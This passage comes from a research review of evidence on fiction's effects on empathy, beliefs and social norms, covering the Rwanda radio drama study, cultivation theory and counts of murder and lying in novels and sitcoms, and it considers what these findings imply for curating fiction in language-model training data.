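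Longer texts did not produce larger effects, which is some evidence against the theory that fiction improves social cognition through practice. However, most of the texts were between 1,500 and 6,000 words, and that range is probably too narrow to test the theory. The effect also did not vary significantly with participants' age, the share of women, whether participants were students, whether they took part online, or whether they rated themselves or took a performance test.

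More of these factors mattered for lifetime reading. The correlation was .16 for fiction and .09 for nonfiction. It was higher in the general public (.21) than among students (.13), and lower in samples with more women. It was also lower in studies that gave participants something to read before testing them (.10) than in the other studies (.17). Studies that avoided self-report found a higher correlation (.19) than studies that used it to measure either reading or ability (.13), so inflated self-reports don't explain the result.

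Publication bias is a bigger worry. Published experiments found an average effect of 0.18, while unpublished ones found 0.04, which is not significantly different from zero. The difference between the two just missed significance (p = 0.051). For lifetime reading, the correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.11 in unpublished ones. That difference was significant, but both correlations were reliably above zero. Other checks were more reassuring. Small published studies did not find significantly larger effects than large ones, and the p-values clustered well below the threshold, as they should when an effect is real. But Wimmer and colleagues point out that the p-value check uses only significant results and can't detect studies that researchers didn't publish because they found no effect. They consider this kind of bias a real possibility.

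The typical experiment was also far too small. With about 50 people in each group, it had an 11 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.14. A failed replication of that size would therefore mean little, and so would a successful one, because a study that small reaches significance only when it overestimates the effect. The average effect may be too low, however, because Wimmer and colleagues ignored tests taken before the reading, even where experiments included them.

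A newer meta-analysis gives a higher figure but deserves much less weight. Liu Chang (2026), in *Empathy and perspective-taking in literary fiction*, combined 14 effects from 12 studies and found g = 0.23. The studies include both experiments and surveys, so the average does not estimate the causal effect of reading. Three of the 14 effects come from one Chinese survey of 602 people. One of these, the largest correlation in the set, is between people's moral identity and their helpful behaviour and does not involve reading at all. Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. For example, one study is listed with 160 participants, but its test statistic would require nearly 800. Liu Chang cautiously concludes that the gains are modest and depend on context, but 0.23 is no reason to revise the estimate from the 70 experiments.

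### Why frequent readers might score higher

The link between lifetime reading and social cognition is small but has appeared repeatedly, including in the teams' failed replications. Its cause is unclear. People who are good at understanding others may enjoy novels more, or a lifetime of reading may gradually strengthen theory of mind. Panero and colleagues consider both among the most plausible explanations. In one Canadian study of 252 people in Liu Chang's review, fiction reading still had a correlation of .14 with social ability after the researchers controlled for personality and gender. But Wimmer and colleagues averaged raw correlations, so education or any other shared cause could account for some or all of the .16.

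Verbal ability is the most troublesome of these. It correlates with fiction reading about four times as strongly as empathy or theory of mind does. People with large vocabularies probably read more, people who read more acquire larger vocabularies, and a large vocabulary raises scores on the eyes test. Frequent readers could therefore do better on the test without being better at reading faces. The same problem might affect the short experiments. Van Kuijk and colleagues speculate that literary prose makes people think harder about the meanings of words, which would help them a few minutes later when they have to choose between four words.

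Priming is a problem for the experiments, even if random assignment works and rules out self-selection. A story about people's feelings may put readers in a frame of mind that makes them more attentive to feelings, and this could wear off within hours. Mar has called it a "mentalizing mental mode". Priming would explain why 6,000 words work no better than 1,500, and how a few minutes of reading can change scores on a test of a supposedly stable trait. If priming is the cause, the experiments and the lifetime studies are measuring different things, and neither is evidence for the other's findings.

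Researchers have also looked for benefits much more than for harms. Only about a fifth of the effects in the 70 experiments concerned anything undesirable, such as prejudice. Some philosophers and psychologists think fiction could sometimes reduce empathy, because people who have already sympathized with a character may feel they have done their part.

### From readers to models

Most participants in these experiments were adults who had dealt with other people every day, and they read for only minutes. Van Kuijk and colleagues remark that it isn't clear why a brief excerpt should make any difference to people with so much social experience. A language model begins pretraining with none. Even on the lowest estimate, Olmo 3's web text contained about 13 billion tokens of creative writing, or very roughly ten billion words. Someone who read a 90,000-word novel every week for sixty years would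 read about 280 million words, so the model's fiction would amount to about 35 such lifetimes of reading.

The small experimental effects and the failed replications are therefore almost no evidence about the value of fiction as training data. A model may learn a great deal about people from a large amount of fiction even if an adult learns nothing from one more story, or it may learn little that it could not learn from forums, letters and news reports. If short stories merely prime their readers, the closest parallel in a model is the prompt. A story placed before a question can change the model's answer without changing the model itself, and the effect lasts only until the conversation ends.

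Lifetime reading is a better comparison with pretraining, and here models have an advantage as research subjects. Developers can train two models that differ only in how much fiction they receive, which would remove self-selection, the explanation that psychologists have found hardest to exclude. Psychologists could not run the same experiment on children, because they would have to raise one group on novels and keep another away from stories.

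Verbal ability would remain a problem, and probably a worse one in models than in people. A model trained on more novels may handle dialogue and words for emotions better, and most tests of a model's theory of mind are written, so a higher score could come from better language skills alone. To tell the difference, researchers would need to check whether training on fiction also improves performance on equally difficult texts that have nothing to do with people's minds.

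Only part of the simulation theory makes sense for a model. Mar and Oatley think readers benefit from fiction's safe distance, but a model is in no danger from true stories either. Their other idea, that fiction simplifies social life and makes its rules easier to see, could apply to any system that learns from examples. Novels also spell out characters' private thoughts, which a transcript of a conversation can't. Kidd and Castano's preference for literary fiction may not carry over to models. The gaps literary fiction leaves are supposed to exercise a human reader, but they could give a model less to learn from, and a romance that explains every feeling might teach it more. BookCorpus had far more romance than literary fiction.

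The distinction between content and process matters more for models than for people. Kidd and Castano reasonably dismissed the idea that their readers had learned facts about people from the stories, because nobody learns much about people from one short text. That argument doesn't hold for a model trained on billions of words of fiction. The model's ability to work out what people want and its expectations about what they do would come from the same material. If stories exaggerate how common betrayal is, a model could become better at following a character's thoughts but worse at estimating how often real people betray each other.

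Moral cognition was the only ability in the lifetime studies with no significant link to reading fiction, and the experiments found no significant effect on it either. If novels do make a model better at understanding people, these results from human readers are not evidence that it will also treat people better.

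## What people learn about norms from stories

Working out what a character thinks is different from adopting the character's ideas about how people behave or ought to behave, but research on stories often doesn't separate the two. *The effects of reading and watching fiction on the development of social cognition* (Rezende and Shigaeff, 2023) says that narratives can help people learn social norms, but most of the 16 studies it reviews measured empathy or theory of mind. The evidence about norms comes from research on persuasion, prejudice, broadcasting and children's honesty. This research shows that people pick up beliefs from stories they know are invented, and that a long-running drama can change what people say one ought to do. It is less clear that fiction changes people's estimates of how often others behave badly.

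### False facts from invented stories

In *The Kidnapping*, a short story that psychologists have used since 1991, a radical group seizes a student named Brad. The kidnapping turns out to be a prank by his parents, his friends and an actor. The characters also make claims about the world, some of them false, such as that brushing your teeth is bad for your gums or that most mental illness is contagious.

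Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis reported in 1997 that students who read a story containing false claims became more willing to accept them, but only if the story was set at a university other than their own. *Fictional narratives change beliefs* (1999) repeated the experiment three times. Students accepted the claims each time, but the setting made no consistent difference.

Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested whether fiction's effect on beliefs lasts. They moved the story *The Kidnapping* to Heidelberg, added a romance and gave it to 58 people, while 23 others read an unrelated story. Each version of *The Kidnapping* contained eight true claims and eight false ones. Half the participants rated their agreement with statements on these topics immediately after reading, and the other half did so two weeks later. Compared with the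 control group, people who had read a false claim agreed less with the truth, by 0.34 points on a nine-point scale immediately and by 0.61 points after two weeks. Reading true claims made no significant difference.

Psychologists call an effect that grows in this way a sleeper effect, and the usual explanation involves losing track of the source. A reader stores the claim along with a reason to doubt it, which is that it came from a story. The vivid claim lasts, while the reason for doubt fades or is no longer linked to the claim in memory. Weeks later, the reader remembers the claim that mental illness is contagious but not the reason to doubt it.

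The experiment supports this explanation less well than the paper's title suggests. Each delay group had only 29 people, and the growth from 0.34 to 0.61 is about one and a half times its standard error. The overall result was statistically significant partly because ratings for the true claims moved in the opposite direction. Appel and Richter acknowledge that they did not test whether anyone had forgotten the source. They suggest reminding people of the story just before they answer, which should remove the sleeper effect if forgetting causes it.

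Forgetting the source can't be the whole explanation, because readers can remember that a claim came from a story and still treat it as their own knowledge. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, had people read short stories and then take a general knowledge test. Readers knew they were using the stories to answer, but reading also made them more likely to believe they had known the answers all along, including wrong answers that people rarely give without having read the story. Reading the stories more than once strengthened the effect.

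People only partly discount a story based on what they know about it. In one experiment, 72 students read stories containing errors, such as a character's remark that the Atlantic is the world's largest ocean. They later gave the wrong answer to 37 percent of the questions on these topics, compared with 5 percent when the story had mentioned the topic without giving an answer. The figure was 32 percent when the narrator had admitted to a bad memory and careless habits, and 41 percent when the narrator seemed reliable. In other experiments, the same story was about equally persuasive whether readers were told it was news or fiction.

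Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023) argue in *Memory of Fictional Information* that people nonetheless mostly keep fiction and real life apart, and that remembering where they learned something can't be the only way they do it. Most people know that unicorns are fictional, for instance, but few could name the book that introduced them to unicorns. Gander and colleagues propose that people also judge whether the content is plausible, and that some memories are linked directly to the idea of fiction.

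They also point out that a novel mixes invented and real things, so readers have to judge item by item which is which. The president in a thriller may be the real one, and readers may take characters' psychological reactions to be true to life even though the characters never lived. This matters for norms because a reader who knows that Mara is invented might well still think that a person behind on her rent would do what Mara did with the wallet. Writers of realistic fiction are supposed to get such behavior right, so knowing that the story is invented gives the reader little reason to doubt it.

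### Prejudice, for better and worse

Several experiments have used fiction to reduce prejudice. Wimmer and colleagues cite work by Johnson and colleagues on racial bias and on prejudice against Arab Muslims, and by Vezzali and colleagues on attitudes to stigmatized groups. In a 2015 study by Vezzali and colleagues, a researcher read and discussed passages from Harry Potter with small groups of Italian schoolchildren over six weeks. Some groups read passages about prejudice, including the scene in which Draco Malfoy insults Hermione because her parents aren't wizards, while others read neutral passages. The passages about prejudice improved attitudes to immigrants, but only among children who identified with Harry.

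These children read a scene of bigotry and became less prejudiced, so depicting bad conduct doesn't always encourage it. But they also talked about the scene with an adult, which readers of a novel seldom do. Discussion seems to matter for other outcomes too. In a trial that Rezende and Shigaeff describe, 133 people watched *The Doctor*, a film about a surgeon who becomes a patient, attended a three-hour workshop, did both, or did neither. The film, the workshop, and the combination all raised empathy scores at first. A month later, only people who had attended the workshop still scored higher.

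According to Wimmer and colleagues, Goffin and Friend raised a more basic objection in 2022, that the experiments show fiction can reduce prejudice but don't rule out that it also increases it. Goffin and Friend also give reasons to think harmful effects are more likely. The experiments can't settle this because researchers chose stories they expected to help. Measuring fiction's average effect on prejudice would require testing a representative sample of what people read, including stories with stock villains and comic foreigners.

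Some indirect evidence suggests that the kind of fiction matters. Castano, Paladino and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to Literary Fiction Is Associated With Lower Psychological Essentialism*, measured how strongly people believe that everyone belongs to a fixed type, a belief that other studies have linked to stereotyping. They expected literary fiction to weaken this belief because its characters are harder to classify, and popular fiction, with its recognizable types, to strengthen it or have no effect. Among 758 Americans, those who recognized more literary authors held the belief less strongly (standardized coefficient −0.18, controlling for education and politics). For popular authors the coefficient was 0.09, not significantly different from zero. A second, preregistered study with 243 people also found the link with literary fiction. Neither study shows that reading caused the difference,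 since people who dislike sorting others into types may prefer literary fiction.

### A radio drama in Rwanda

The most informative experiment on norms took place in Rwanda ten years after the 1994 genocide, in which radio broadcasts had encouraged the killing. In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), Paluck tested *New Dawn*, a soap opera that a nongovernmental organization had produced to promote reconciliation. In the drama, land is short and the government favours one of two fictional communities. The poorer community eventually attacks the other. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love, start a youth coalition for peace and defy the leaders who want war.

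Paluck matched twelve communities in pairs and randomly assigned one community in each pair to hear *New Dawn* for a year, while the other heard a soap opera about health. There were 40 adults in each community, 480 in all. Every month, research assistants brought a stereo and played four episodes to the group, who shouted advice at the characters and laughed when the lovers were reunited. At the end of the year, the listeners said how much they agreed with various statements.

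| Statement | Kind of statement | Difference among *New Dawn* listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Mass violence comes about suddenly | Personal belief | None |
| People who stand by share responsibility for evil | Personal belief | None |
| Marriage between groups contributes to peace | Personal belief | None |
| Recovery from trauma is possible | Personal belief | Agreed less, against the drama's message |
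| I advise my children to marry only within our group | Social norm | Agreed less |
| It is naive to trust | Social norm | Agreed less |
| If we disagree with something, we should keep quiet | Social norm | Agreed less |
| I should never talk about what has made me suffer | Social norm | Agreed less |
| There is mistrust in my community | Social norm | None |

The effect on marriage advice was among the largest. Someone with a 50 percent chance of telling their children to marry within the group would have had roughly a 40 percent chance after a year of listening to *New Dawn*. Listeners became more willing to allow mixed marriages, but they were no more convinced than anyone else that such marriages bring peace.

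Their behaviour changed too. At a farewell party, Paluck gave each community a stereo and a set of tapes to share, and observers recorded the discussion. The first speaker usually proposed handing everything to the local authority. Seven dissenting opinions followed in the six communities that had heard *New Dawn*, compared with one in the six that had heard the health drama. People suggested, for example, that the group should elect someone to look after the stereo. Listeners didn't know this conversation was part of the study, so they had little reason to perform for the researchers.

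Paluck concludes that the drama changed perceived norms but not personal beliefs, though this depends on how one classifies the statements. "We should keep quiet" could express a listener's own opinion as easily as a perception of what the community approves of. Most of the statements on which the drama changed responses are injunctive in Cialdini's terms, meaning they are about what one should do. The drama did not change agreement with the plainest descriptive statement, that there is mistrust in the community, which was around 3 on a scale from 1 to 4 in both groups. So the experiment is better evidence that a story can change people's sense of what is right than that it can change their beliefs about what others do.

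The listeners' own experience may explain why some of their beliefs did not change. The writers of *New Dawn* wanted to teach that violence builds up gradually, but many participants had lived through the genocide and remembered it differently. "When the violence began, it fell upon us like a sudden rain," one of them said. They also knew their neighbours, so they could learn little from a soap opera about how far to trust them. Fiction may have more influence on beliefs about things its audience has never seen.

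Listening in a group may have mattered as much as the drama. Listeners could see how their neighbours reacted, and a cheer for the lovers is direct evidence of what they approve of. Paluck did not vary whether people listened together or alone, so the experiment can't separate the influence of the plot from that of the audience.

### Television and fear of crime

The communication researcher George Gerbner's cultivation theory is about the kind of belief that did not change in Rwanda. Callanan and Rosenberger explain in *Cultivation Theory* that Gerbner was more interested in how repeated patterns on television shape viewers' idea of social reality than in whether viewers copy what they see. Television drama contains far more violent crime than most viewers' lives do. According to the theory, someone who watches it for years will therefore come to believe that the world is dangerous and that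 people can't be trusted, which Gerbner called "mean world" syndrome.

Heavy viewers differ slightly from light viewers in the direction the theory predicts. A meta-analysis of studies from the 1970s onward combined 3,842 effects from 406 samples and found an average effect equivalent to a correlation of .107, so television viewing accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in viewers' beliefs. The effect has remained stable over the decades and is larger for total viewing than for viewing of any particular genre. It is also larger in small samples, which can be a sign of publication bias. Most of this research consists of surveys, so the correlation may exist partly because people who are already fearful stay at home and watch more television.

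*Violence in Popular U.S. Prime Time TV Dramas* avoids that problem by following the country over time instead of comparing individuals. The study compared yearly changes in the violence of popular American shows from 1972 to 2010 with changes in public opinion. In years when the shows became more violent, more people said they were afraid of crime, regardless of changes in the crime rate. But their estimates of how much crime there was did not follow the violence on television. The series has fewer than 40 yearly observations, and much else changed in those years, but the result suggests that fiction can affect how people feel about an event without affecting how common they think it is.

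Other findings also complicate the theory. Abdallah and Jöckel cite research in which the mean-world effect was particularly strong among people who watched nonfictional "reality" crime shows. Perhaps viewers discount drama somewhat and give more weight to programmes that claim to show real crimes. In a survey of 1,021 Croatians by Pavić, Šincek and Milić (2025), people who watched more television trusted others more and believed more strongly that the world is just, and through these beliefs were less afraid of becoming victims, which is the opposite of what Gerbner predicted. The participants volunteered from an online panel, so they may not represent the country, but the result makes sense if viewers remember that the murderer was caught as well as the murder itself.

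Violent media may also change how people interpret each other. *Violent Media and Hostile Appraisals*, a meta-analysis of 37 studies with 10,410 participants, found an average correlation of .20 between exposure to violent media and a tendency to see hostility in other people's actions, including ambiguous ones such as a shove that might have been an accident. This is nearly twice the average cultivation effect. It suggests that someone could learn suspicion from violent stories without forming a belief about national crime rates. But violent media includes more than fiction, and the correlation may exist because hostile people prefer violent media.

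### Moral lessons for children

Adults often tell children stories to teach them to behave, and psychologists have tested whether this works. In an experiment that Kang Lee and colleagues published in 2014, an experimenter told children aged three to seven not to peek at a hidden toy and left each child alone with it. Most children peeked. The experimenter then read each child a story and asked them to tell the truth about whether they had peeked. Children who heard "George Washington and the Cherry Tree", in which the boy confesses and his father praises him, were more likely to admit peeking than children who heard a story unrelated to honesty. "Pinocchio", in which a liar's nose grows, and "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", in which nobody believes a liar when a wolf comes, had no such effect. When the team rewrote the Washington story so that he lied and suffered for it, it no longer made children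 more likely to confess.

All three stories have the same moral, but only the one that worked showed a child in a situation much like the listener's doing the right thing and being glad of it afterwards. The other two gave children a reason to fear being caught, and that fear may even be a reason to keep lying.

Young children can also miss a story's moral. In 2008, Mares and Acosta showed kindergartners an episode of *Clifford the Big Red Dog* in which dogs are at first afraid of a three-legged newcomer and later accept him. The episode was about accepting people with disabilities, but many of the children thought the lesson was about three-legged dogs. Ostrov, Gentile and Crick reported in 2006 that preschoolers who had watched more educational programmes were more likely to hurt others by excluding them or threatening to end friendships. They suggested that such programmes spend much more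 time on a quarrel than on its resolution, and that young children may not connect the two. This was a correlation in a small sample, so it doesn't show that the programmes caused the behaviour.

There is little evidence that adults who read more fiction are better at moral thinking. Wimmer, Currie and Friend (2021), in *Testing correlates of lifetime exposure to print fiction following a multi-method approach*, gave 150 university students several tests and found no evidence that those who had read more fiction did better on moral cognition. However, a study this small could easily have missed a weak link.

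Even a much larger study of this kind would provide little evidence about whether people adopt norms from fiction, because it would measure how much people read but not which books they read. Suppose one person spends years reading novels that portray revenge as admirable, and another reads just as many that portray it as wrong. If both adopt the view in their novels, their attitudes toward revenge will shift in opposite directions, and the correlation between amount of reading and approval of revenge will be zero.

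### When people learn the events and when they learn the verdict

A story usually conveys a verdict on its events, through a punishment, a narrator's remark or the characters' reactions. These studies suggest that audiences are most likely to adopt the verdict when characters demonstrate the approved behaviour. The young George Washington confesses and the lovers in *New Dawn* defy their leaders, so audiences could copy them directly. When a story only shows wrong behaviour and condemns it, the audience has to work out the alternative, which children often fail to do. The Harry Potter study is a partial exception, since passages that showed prejudice still reduced it in children, but those children had a hero to side with and an adult to help them draw the conclusion.

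The events in a story are more likely to influence the audience when the story contains no judgment of them, or when the audience doesn't connect the judgment to them. Brazil's telenovelas are an example from outside the laboratory. In more than 60 percent of them, the main female character had no children, partly because small families keep the cast manageable. The Globo network, which broadcast them, reached different parts of the country at different times, for reasons that had little to do with family life. Economists found that women in areas with Globo were 0.6 percentage points less likely to give birth in a given year. The telenovelas contained no advice to have fewer children, but their heroines were also rich and glamorous, so viewers could have inferred that small families were common, admirable, or both.

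That ambiguity makes it hard to apply the human evidence to the third premise of the case for curation, that models take norms from what stories depict. The evidence does make the premise more plausible, because people clearly take some norms from stories they know are invented. But a person who sees an act in a story usually also sees how the characters and the rest of the audience feel about it, whereas a model in pretraining has only the text. The model also learns to predict every word, so if a quarrel runs for two hundred pages and the reconciliation for five, it gets far more practice at predicting the quarrel.

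## How far fiction exaggerates conflict, deception and wrongdoing

Characters in American novels are murdered hundreds of times as often as real Americans. But private letters and diaries use words for violent death about as often as novels do, so part of the exaggeration may come from writing in general rather than from fiction. Researchers have also counted lies in sitcoms and surveyed people about their own lies, but the two sets of figures are too different to show whether fiction exaggerates lying. The second premise of the case for curation, that fiction overrepresents conflict, deception and wrongdoing, is therefore well supported for killing but largely untested for everything else.

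### How the unit changes the answer

Overrepresentation can be written as a ratio:

overrepresentation = rate of the event in the text ÷ rate of the event in the life the text portrays

A ratio of 1 means that the event is as common in the text as in life. The ratio can change enormously depending on whether the rates are measured per person, per word or in some other unit. Suppose an 80,000-word novel follows a heroine and nine people she knows for a year, during which one of the ten murders another. In 1990, the homicide rate for Americans aged 15 to 49 was 15 per 100,000. An American who knew 150 people of that age would therefore expect 150 × 15 / 100,000 = 0.0225 murders among them each year, or about one every 44 years. Suppose also that the novel uses words such as "murder" and "killer" 40 times, and that a real diary uses them at the same rate per word.

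| Unit | In the novel | In the comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per book (one year of the heroine's life) | 1 murder among people she knows | 0.0225 murders among a real person's acquaintances | 44 |
| Per character-year | 10,000 murders per 100,000 characters | 15 per 100,000 adults | 667 |
| Per thousand words | 0.5 words about killing | 0.5 words about killing in the diary | 1 |

The ratio also depends on how much time the plot covers. If the same murder happened in a story set over a weekend, the ratio per character-year would rise from 667 to more than 120,000.

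Word counts from fiction can't be compared with how often things happen in life, only with word counts from other writing. In *Distributions of words across narrative time in 27,266 novels*, McClure (2017) found the word "death" 593,893 times in about 2.5 billion words of American fiction, or roughly 21 times in a 90,000-word novel. That rate may be higher or lower than in history, news or gossip.

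Both rates could matter for a language model. The rate per character-year may affect what it learns about the dangers people face, and the rate per thousand words affects how much of its training consists of predicting talk about killing.

### Deaths in 744 novels

The best count of deaths comes from *Why people die in novels* by Morin, Acerbi and Sobchuk (2019). They read Wikipedia summaries of 744 twentieth-century American novels, with at most one per author and none for children or young adults. They counted the characters each summary identified individually and recorded which of them died and how. At least one character died in 489 of the novels.

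To get yearly rates, the researchers also needed to know how much time each plot covered, which summaries often leave out. Two of them independently picked out the novels that seemed to span a year or less. These two often disagreed, so the researchers kept only the 180 novels that both had chosen and treated each as lasting exactly one year. For comparison, they used 1990 death rates for Americans aged 15 to 49, since main characters of novels tend to be fairly young.

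The table gives deaths per 100,000 people or characters per year, and the ratios are calculated from those rates. "General fiction" excludes crime, spy and war novels, thrillers, science fiction and fantasy.

| Cause of death | Real Americans | All 180 novels | Ratio | General fiction (82 novels) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 15 | 10,909 | 727 | 6,233 | 416 |
| Suicide | 16 | 2,068 | 129 | 2,439 | 152 |
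| Accident | 34 | 2,052 | 60 | 1,782 | 52 |
| Natural causes | 107 | 3,131 | 29 | 4,732 | 44 |
| All causes | 173 | 19,000 | 110 | 16,108 | 93 |

In these novels, about one character in nine is murdered each year, and even in general fiction the figure is one in sixteen. The figures for general fiction are probably a better guide to novels as a whole, because violent genres such as thrillers and war novels made up 43 percent of the novels with short plots but only 21 percent of the full 744. When every novel counts equally, the 98 novels outside general fiction had a homicide rate of about 14,800 per 100,000, nearly a thousand times the real-world rate.

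The ratios are much lower when the comparison is with a more violent or sicklier population. Morin and colleagues also used the highest estimates they could find in data for several places, including Afghanistan, Mexico, Russia and South Africa. Murder is 120 times as common in the novels as it is at the highest homicide rate, 91 per 100,000, and 68 times as common in general fiction. Natural deaths are only 1.6 times as common as they are at the highest real rate. The excess of natural deaths may therefore be largely due to using young American adults as the baseline, but murder is still far more common in the novels than in any real population in the data.

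Treating every plot as a full year understates the yearly death rate in plots that last less than a year and overstates it in longer ones. But a twofold or threefold error would hardly matter when the ratio is in the hundreds. The researchers also compared the causes of death as shares of all deaths, which doesn't require guessing how long each plot lasts. Homicide accounted for 44 percent of deaths across the 489 novels and 27 percent in general fiction, compared with 8 percent among real Americans aged 15 to 49. Accidents accounted for 8 percent of deaths in the novels and 19 percent in reality.

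The use of summaries is a more serious problem. Someone summarizing a novel will probably mention a minor character who is killed but leave out those who survive, which inflates the death rate among the characters counted. If each novel of general fiction had five times as many characters as its summary, and all the omitted ones survived, the homicide ratio would fall from 416 to 83. That would still be an enormous exaggeration, but it shows that the exact figure is unreliable.

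Mar and Oatley wrote in 2008 that most fiction strives for psychological and social realism, even in fantastical settings. Their simulation theory underlies the argument for fiction as social training. Morin and colleagues reply that killing is a kind of social interaction and fiction "blatantly flouts realism" about it. Both claims could be true if a novel portrays the jealousy behind a murder realistically but greatly exaggerates how often jealous people kill.

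### Words for death in letters and diaries

Morin and colleagues ran a second study to test whether fiction overstates violent death more than other writing does, which a comparison with mortality statistics can't show. They compared 811 novels in English by women, published between 1751 and 1953, with 10,810 letters and diary entries by 156 American women from 1675 to 1953. They left out newspapers, because journalists may tell stories much as novelists do, and any diarist or letter writer who had published in her lifetime. They then used a computer to count words for natural death and words for violent death, such as "killer", "execution" and "war".

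Novels did not contain more words for violent death than private documents did, although the researchers had predicted in a preregistered plan that they would. Whether a text was a novel or a private document did not help to predict how many such words it contained, and the estimate for novels was very slightly lower. Novels for adults did contain more words for natural death than letters did, but no more than diaries.

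One possible explanation was that the letters and diaries used these words loosely. To check, one researcher read every passage in them containing a word for violent death. In more than three quarters of cases, the writer meant an actual killing, war or execution, and had not just read about it in a newspaper or novel.

The two studies are compatible because they compare fiction with different things. The first finds far more murders in novels than in life, while the second finds that novels discuss violent death about as much as private writing does. Both results make sense if private writing also exaggerates violence. A woman who has never known anyone to die by violence might write three pages about a hanging in the next town and nothing about the thousands of days on which nobody was killed.

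Word counts also don't distinguish between many deaths and many mentions of one death. A detective novel that uses the word "murder" a hundred times about a single victim would get the same score as a diary that mentions a hundred separate deaths in a war.

The second study has limits that make fiction look less violent by comparison. Its word list includes "war", and its private documents cover the years of the American Civil War and both world wars, when a woman with a brother in the army might use the word in every letter. The list therefore combines war with violent crime, which a developer worried about bad conduct would want to separate. The novels include 188 children's books and stop in 1953, so they probably contain less violence than modern thrillers. The study gives good reason to doubt that killing is especially characteristic of fiction, but it doesn't show that diaries contain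 as much killing as thrillers.

### Reporting bias

If letters and diaries do exaggerate violent death, that is an example of reporting bias. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) showed how large this bias can be, using phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text collected around 2006. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times, compared with 725,000 for "breathed" and 610,000 for "hugged". "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time".

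Crashes allow a fuller comparison because official statistics exist for them. In 2006, the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes, but plane crashes appeared more than twice as often in the web text. It contained about 7,300 mentions for each plane crash and fewer than three for each motorcycle crash. These figures are rough because the web text also covers crashes from other years and countries, but that can't explain such a large gap.

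Most of this happens because writers leave out what readers already know, such as that a living person is breathing, and write about what interests people, whether or not it is typical. Gordon and Van Durme add that the bias varies with the kind of text. Sports pages overreport matches, for example, and fiction has a different bias from an encyclopedia.

Acerbi writes in *The ordeal simulation hypothesis*, his own account of the study of novels, that news also overrepresents killing. He doubts that any psychological theory should apply to fiction alone. He had earlier found about five times as many negative articles as positive ones in a small sample of online misinformation. Writers of misinformation, like writers of fiction, can invent whatever attracts readers, but they present it as true.

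Nobody seems to have used the same method to compare murders per character-year, or per person mentioned, in novels, news and memoirs. A developer would need that comparison to predict the effect of removing novels from a corpus.

Text contains some evidence about what is normal, even when how often it mentions events is misleading. Gordon and Van Durme point out that a sentence such as "I hadn't slept in days" reveals that people usually sleep every day. Similarly, a novel in which one murder horrifies a village and brings detectives from the capital implies that murder is rare there. Readers and researchers who only count the killings in novels would miss this.

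Direct experience normally protects people from reporting bias. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites blind people as an exception, because their beliefs about the colours of animals reflect the poor information about colour in sighted people's speech. Only experiments on language models can show whether they also inherit distorted frequencies.

### Lying in life and in sitcoms

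Deception is harder to assess than murder because there are no official statistics on it. In *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, Serota, Levine and Boster (2010) asked 1,000 American adults in an online survey how many times they had lied in the past 24 hours. The question counted any deliberate attempt to mislead, including kind and trivial lies. The average was 1.65 lies, but 60 percent of people reported none, and about 5 percent accounted for half of all the lies reported, including one person who reported 53.

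In earlier studies, small groups of people kept diaries of their lies, and the averages ranged from 0.59 to 1.96 a day. All these figures depend on people remembering and admitting their lies, so the true numbers may be higher.

*Lying in Familial Relationships as Portrayed in Domestic Sitcoms Since the Recession* (Bressler, 2014) found 589 lies in 84 episodes of family comedies, or seven per episode. Whether sitcom characters lie more than real people depends on whether lies are counted per day or per hour on screen. Suppose an episode runs for 22 minutes and shows one day in the lives of six characters. Each character then tells about 1.2 lies a day, slightly fewer than the 1.65 told by the average American in the survey. Per hour on screen, however, each character tells about 3.2 lies, roughly 31 times the rate of a real person, who tells about 0.1 per hour over 16 waking hours.

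Neither calculation is clearly right. An episode leaves out the hours in which its characters sleep, drive and do laundry, so the rate per screen hour mostly reflects how the episode was edited. The daily rate is accurate only if the characters tell no lies off screen. The two counts also include different lies. A researcher watching a sitcom can spot every lie the script reveals, including ones the character would never admit to, while the survey includes lies that nobody but the liar noticed.

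Fiction might exaggerate how serious or selfish lies are more than how often people tell them. *Lying in prime time* (1992) found that liars in network sitcoms acted mainly out of self-interest. To show that real liars' motives differ, researchers would have to classify real lies by the same scheme.

Lying is also so common that fiction has less room to exaggerate how many people do it. About 40 percent of the Americans in the survey had lied that day, so even a novel in which every character lied every day would overrepresent liars by a factor of only 2.5, whereas homicide is rare enough to be exaggerated several hundred times. Some fairly consequential lies are common too. Serota and colleagues cite an estimate that candidates lie in 28 to 75 percent of job interviews, and a survey in which 92 percent of students admitted having lied to a current or potential sexual partner. A novel in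 which half the characters deceive their lovers may therefore be closer to life than one in which a sixteenth of them are murdered each year.

There seems to be no good comparison between lying in novels or children's stories and lying in real life. Fiction may well overrepresent deception, especially elaborate schemes and long betrayals, but the available counts don't establish that it does.

### Folktales, films and other wrongdoing

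Lying and violence are common in folktales. In a Vietnamese tale that Vuong, Ho and colleagues (2019) retell in *On how religions could accidentally incite lies and violence*, a repentant robber cuts open his own chest to offer his heart to the Buddha. A monk promises to deliver the heart, fails, and turns into a bird. For 307 such tales, the researchers recorded whether the main character lied, whether the character used violence, and whether things turned out well. Their model estimates how lying and violence relate to the ending, not how common they are.

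Even a simple count from these tales would be hard to interpret. The coding records only whether the main character ever lies, and a tale can cover years or a whole life. Nearly every real person lies at some point in their life, so a high share of main characters who lie could be realistic. Violence would be more informative, but a comparison would need an estimate of how many people in old Vietnam ever used violence.

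American action, thriller, crime and adventure films are plainly more violent than most people's lives, but the people who kill in them resemble real killers in some respects. For a master's thesis, *Through The Looking Glass*, Gent coded 3,378 violent incidents in synopses of 1,396 such films released between 1973 and 2011. Synopses averaged a little over two incidents each, and more than half of the incidents were fatal. The table compares the fatal incidents with the official American statistics that Gent cites, leaving out characters whose sex the synopsis doesn't give.

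| Share of killings | In the films | In real homicides |
|---|---|---|
| Killer is male | 88% | 88% (2008) |
| Victim is male | 88% | 80% (2008) |
| Killer uses a firearm | 48% | nearly 70% (2009) |
| Killer uses a blade | 9% | 13% (2009) |

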